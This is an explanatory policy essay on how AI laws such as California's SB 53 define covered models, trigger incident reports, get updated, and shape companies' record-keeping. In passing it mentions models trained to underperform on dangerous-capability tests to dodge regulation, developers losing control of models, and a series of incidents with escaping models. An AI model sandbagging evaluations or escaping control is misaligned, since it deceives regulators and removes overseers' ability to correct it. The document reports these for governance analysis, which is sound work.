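SB 53 sets criteria for the state technology department's review of the definitions. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a company should if possible be able to tell early and easily whether it is covered, and outsiders should be able to check. A threshold based on training computation gives companies early notice but is hard for outsiders to verify. Sacks put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, at least ten times what Anthropic reports for most of its own. Sacks and Anthropic may have been referring to different models, but an outsider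 can't resolve the discrepancy without the developers' records.

| Measure | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Relation to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Yes | Only with the developer's records | Weakens as training methods improve |
| Company revenue | Yes | Yes, if the company publishes accounts | Very weak |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly, by forecast | Only with access to the model | Partial |
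| Tests of dangerous abilities | No | Yes, if they can run the tests | Closest, until models outgrow the tests |

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the main stage of training, so lower is better. Researchers often convert it to perplexity by raising the constant e to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.6 gives a perplexity of about 5, equivalent on average to choosing among five equally likely continuations. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

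Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in reply. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer.

Tests of dangerous abilities measure the risk more directly. But a company learns the results only after it has trained the model, and it could train the model to do badly on the tests to avoid regulation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These figures describe a company instead of a model, so they suit dangers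 that arise before a release.

The EU's AI Act combines a numerical threshold with official judgment. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can contest this, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users. A mixed test gives companies less certainty than a fixed threshold, but it is the better design because officials can rely on the number in routine cases and correct the result when it misclassifies a model.

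### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Once a system is covered, the law needs a trigger for reporting. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need international attention and tried it on ten cases. For each case, they asked whether the procedure would have flagged the incident, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to find where the result changed.

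The procedure has eight criteria. Two are whether AI was a cause and whether the law excludes the field, as it often does for military uses. Another covers events that call for immediate escalation even without harm: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, or a developer losing control. All other incidents are grouped by common root cause, then assessed on how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it can be reversed, and whether a near miss reveals a wider weakness.

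Five of the ten cases led to escalation. They included the Grok images, psychological harm from chatbots, and a state-backed hacking campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool. Two other cases led to a lower-level alert. In one of these, researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database holding about 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents.

The procedure discarded the other three. One concerned an allegation that OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, that the company had not told the authorities, and that the user later carried out a school shooting. The researchers treated AI as a possible way to detect the danger, not a cause of it, so the case failed at the first step. A causation test can therefore exclude a company's failure to act on a warning, which the Raines also allege in their complaint.

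The study covers the law as of April 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. The procedure's immediate triggers include loss of control, so it would have escalated the breach even though nobody was hurt.

Gomez and colleagues use the ten cases to identify four faults in existing laws. First, most triggers require proof of harm, but a developer may see the danger without seeing the harm. For example, it can tell that someone has stolen a model's weights, but not what the thief did with them. World Health Organization rules avoid this problem for smallpox by requiring countries to report even a single case. The researchers would drop the requirement of harm where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results.

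The laws also assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, but an official who scored each image separately might never have given a high severity rating. By contrast, DORA, the EU's rules on banks' computer systems, requires firms to combine incidents that have the same root cause.

Thresholds can be too vague or too high. The AI Act refers to infringing "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which a developer cannot easily identify from its data. SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage are clear but exclude much serious harm. DORA uses several moderate figures, such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption longer than 24 hours, or losses above €100,000.

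The last fault is the hardest to repair because some harms have no beginning or end that would make them an incident. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. (Gomez and colleagues include suicidal thoughts in this figure, but OpenAI counted those separately.) If a law made each such conversation reportable, the regulator would receive more reports than it could handle, but a law triggered only by a single disaster would miss the problem.

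The researchers propose adapting the way banks monitor fraud. Banks expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. Suppose 0.15% of a chatbot's 800 million weekly users normally show signs of suicidal planning, and a new model raises the share to 0.20% for a month. That is 400,000 more people a week, and the company would have to report the change even if no single conversation met the threshold for reporting.

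This idea is promising, but a baseline can make a high level of distress look normal, particularly if the company sets it. A company that improved its detector would also find more cases and appear to be getting worse. Regulators would need common definitions, which don't exist yet, and a rule that companies run the old and new detectors on the same sample before comparing results.

Ten cases can't show how often real laws miss incidents. The researchers also designed the procedure they tested and made the judgements themselves. The study is most useful as a list of faults that drafters can check for.

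### 480 incidents and three frameworks

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* uses a larger sample and a cruder method. The researchers started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, after removing malicious misuse, scams, copyright disputes and other cases. They then used automated keyword searches of press reports and the database's labels to look for signs that companies had done what was called for by the AI Act, European privacy law (the GDPR), and the voluntary risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

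| What the researchers looked for | Framework | Incidents without evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | AI Act | 77.1% |
| A serious-incident report | AI Act | 82.9% of those where the duty was relevant |
| Continuous monitoring | NIST | 90.6% |
| Recall, suspension or removal of the system | NIST | 42.5% |
| A data protection impact assessment | GDPR | 99.6% |

These percentages do not measure lawbreaking. The AI Act's monitoring and reporting duties for high-risk systems had not taken effect when the study appeared in May 2026, and fewer than half of the incidents fell under the GDPR. Evidence may also be missing because journalists had no reason to mention a document. Companies seldom publish their data protection assessments, so the 99.6% reflects news coverage more than compliance. Nobody has yet compared the automated coding with the judgement of legal experts.

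In the study, companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents themselves. Of those 24, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders found. The researchers warn that the internal group is small and that well-run companies may be better at everything. Their coding also counted how an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring, so a company that detected its own incident earned part of its good score by definition.

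The count of 24 is more informative than the comparison, although the database leaves out problems that companies found and fixed without disclosing them. If outsiders find most of the failures that become public, a law that starts its reporting deadline when the developer discovers an incident also needs to give outsiders a way to report. SB 53 lets the public report critical safety incidents to the state.

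### Who updates the rule

A legislature has the best claim to decide whom a law covers, but it is slow. SB 53's review clause requires the technology department to recommend changes to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, and annual reports follow with no end date, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power and kept the final decision for themselves.

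Kaplan's statement about Claude came four weeks before the first report was due. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, and that a faster start generally needs a two-thirds vote, a budget bill or emergency powers. If the department recommends a new threshold in January 2027 and legislators agree that year, the change would normally apply from January 2028, about 13 months after Kaplan's statement.

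An agency can change rules faster than a legislature can. In the EU, the Commission can amend the AI Act's 10^25 threshold without a new statute, though the Parliament or the member states can block the change. A California bill announced in December 2026 would limit how much computing power the five fastest-moving laboratories devote to AI that improves itself, and would let the state's emergency office adjust the limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The objection is that unelected officials would decide who bears the costs, and that companies would have only one office to lobby. A legislature could partly address this objection by setting a range, such as 10^25 to 10^26 operations, and letting the agency choose a figure within it after public comment.

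A standards body, a committee of engineers and other specialists, can write detailed tests that legislators and most officials could not. But companies supply much of the expertise, and the work can run late, as it did for the AI Act's high-risk duties. California is trying a related approach with SB 813, a 2026 law that lets the state approve independent organisations to assess AI systems. The criteria are due by May 2027, and the law does not require developers to hire an approved organisation.

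SB 53 mostly leaves companies to update their own safety rules. A large developer writes its own safety framework, reviews it at least once a year, and publishes any important change with the reasons for it. The developer can respond to a new danger within days. But the state can penalise it for breaking its promises, so its lawyers have a reason to keep those promises vague.

In a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and co-authors defend this arrangement as an answer to what they call an "evidence dilemma". If a government acts early, it may entrench a bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is Collingridge's dilemma compressed into a few years. "Trust but verify", an approach first set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), is meant to avoid the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that the government can check.

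So far SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Legislators removed the audit requirement, and the state mainly sees what companies send it. Expertise is also scarce. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California office that receives incident reports. The report acknowledges that California needs stronger independent evaluation and better information about serious incidents, and calls SB 53 a first step.

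California has moved towards more verification. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with escaping models, Newsom issued an order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Under the resulting recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to order a dangerous model shut down (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Standards for every company would make the computing threshold less important, but they would also cover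 the small developers it was meant to exempt.

Legislators can force themselves to revisit a law by adding a sunset clause, which makes the law expire on a set date unless they renew it. Utah's 2024 AI law was due to expire in May 2025, and the legislature extended it to 2027. Similarly, NHTSA has to renew White House approval for its crash-reporting order every three years. But a useful protection can disappear because a divided legislature does nothing. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed this way in 2004, after ten years.

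It would be safer for AI laws to set an expiry date for the numerical threshold and keep the duty permanent. The 10^26 threshold could lapse after two years, for example, and the technology department's recommended figure could then replace it automatically unless legislators chose another.

### Broad standards and precise rules

Drafters also choose between a precise rule and a broad standard. The steamboat law of 1852 set a precise pressure limit, while the 1838 law relied on an inspector's opinion. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the law professor Louis Kaplow, argues that a rule takes more work to write, because someone has to find the right number in advance, but less work to apply than a standard, which companies and courts have to interpret in each case. Rules are therefore worth the effort for conduct that happens often.

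By this reasoning, precise rules suit car crashes and requests for sexual images, which give officials thousands of similar cases to learn from. Escapes by frontier models are rarer and more varied, so a standard such as "reasonable safeguards" suits them better. Rapid changes in technology strengthen the case for standards, since lawmakers would have to keep updating a numerical threshold. A threshold is also easy to avoid. A developer that planned a training run slightly above 10^26 operations could cut its data a little and stay outside SB 53.

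However, precise rules are much easier to enforce. A prosecutor can prove that a developer missed a 15-day deadline by comparing two dates. To prove that a safeguard was unreasonable, the prosecutor needs expert witnesses and the developer's cooperation, and the developer can afford more experts. Small companies may also prefer precise rules because they can understand them without a large legal department.

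A law can combine precise and broad rules. Reporting duties should be precise, with deadlines and a list of events that must be reported, because a company deciding whether to report itself will interpret any ambiguity in its own favour. Safety duties can be broad if an agency regularly publishes tests that show what currently counts as reasonable.

### Lawsuits and the records companies keep

Reporting and review both depend on companies recording what goes wrong, and American law gives them reasons not to. Before a trial, a plaintiff can demand a company's internal documents, and evidence that the company knew about a danger can greatly increase what it has to pay. The Raines' complaint, for example, cites the number of Adam's messages that OpenAI's own monitoring allegedly flagged for self-harm. A company that never scanned for self-harm would have no such number to disclose.

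Some duties add to the problem because they apply only once a company knows something. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, and SB 243's extra protections for minors apply only if the company knows a user is a minor. Courts can ask what a careful company should have known, which limits the advantage of not looking. But a family would have to prove what the company should have known without the records that would have made the case easy.

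Confidential reporting solves only part of this. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, but that alone does not prevent a court from ordering the company to disclose the same facts. A safe harbour like the one GovAI proposes could go further, as long as victims keep access to the evidence they need.

American medicine has a workable compromise. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send analyses of their mistakes to specialist organisations. Plaintiffs generally cannot obtain those analyses, but they can still obtain the patient's medical record. An AI law could likewise protect engineers' discussion of why a safeguard failed while leaving chat logs, sensor data and agents' activity records open to the people harmed. The law would also have to specify which of these records companies must keep, or a company could protect itself by recording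 nothing. Federal courts already have a related rule that plaintiffs generally cannot use a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, so a developer can strengthen a filter after a death without the change counting as an admission.

California's SB 813 gives companies a modest incentive to have their AI systems audited. If someone sues over harm from a system, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the company's liability, according to Moses. A good audit would help the company's defence, but a bad one would give the plaintiff dated evidence that the company knew about the problem. Voluntary audits will therefore appeal most to companies that already expect to pass.
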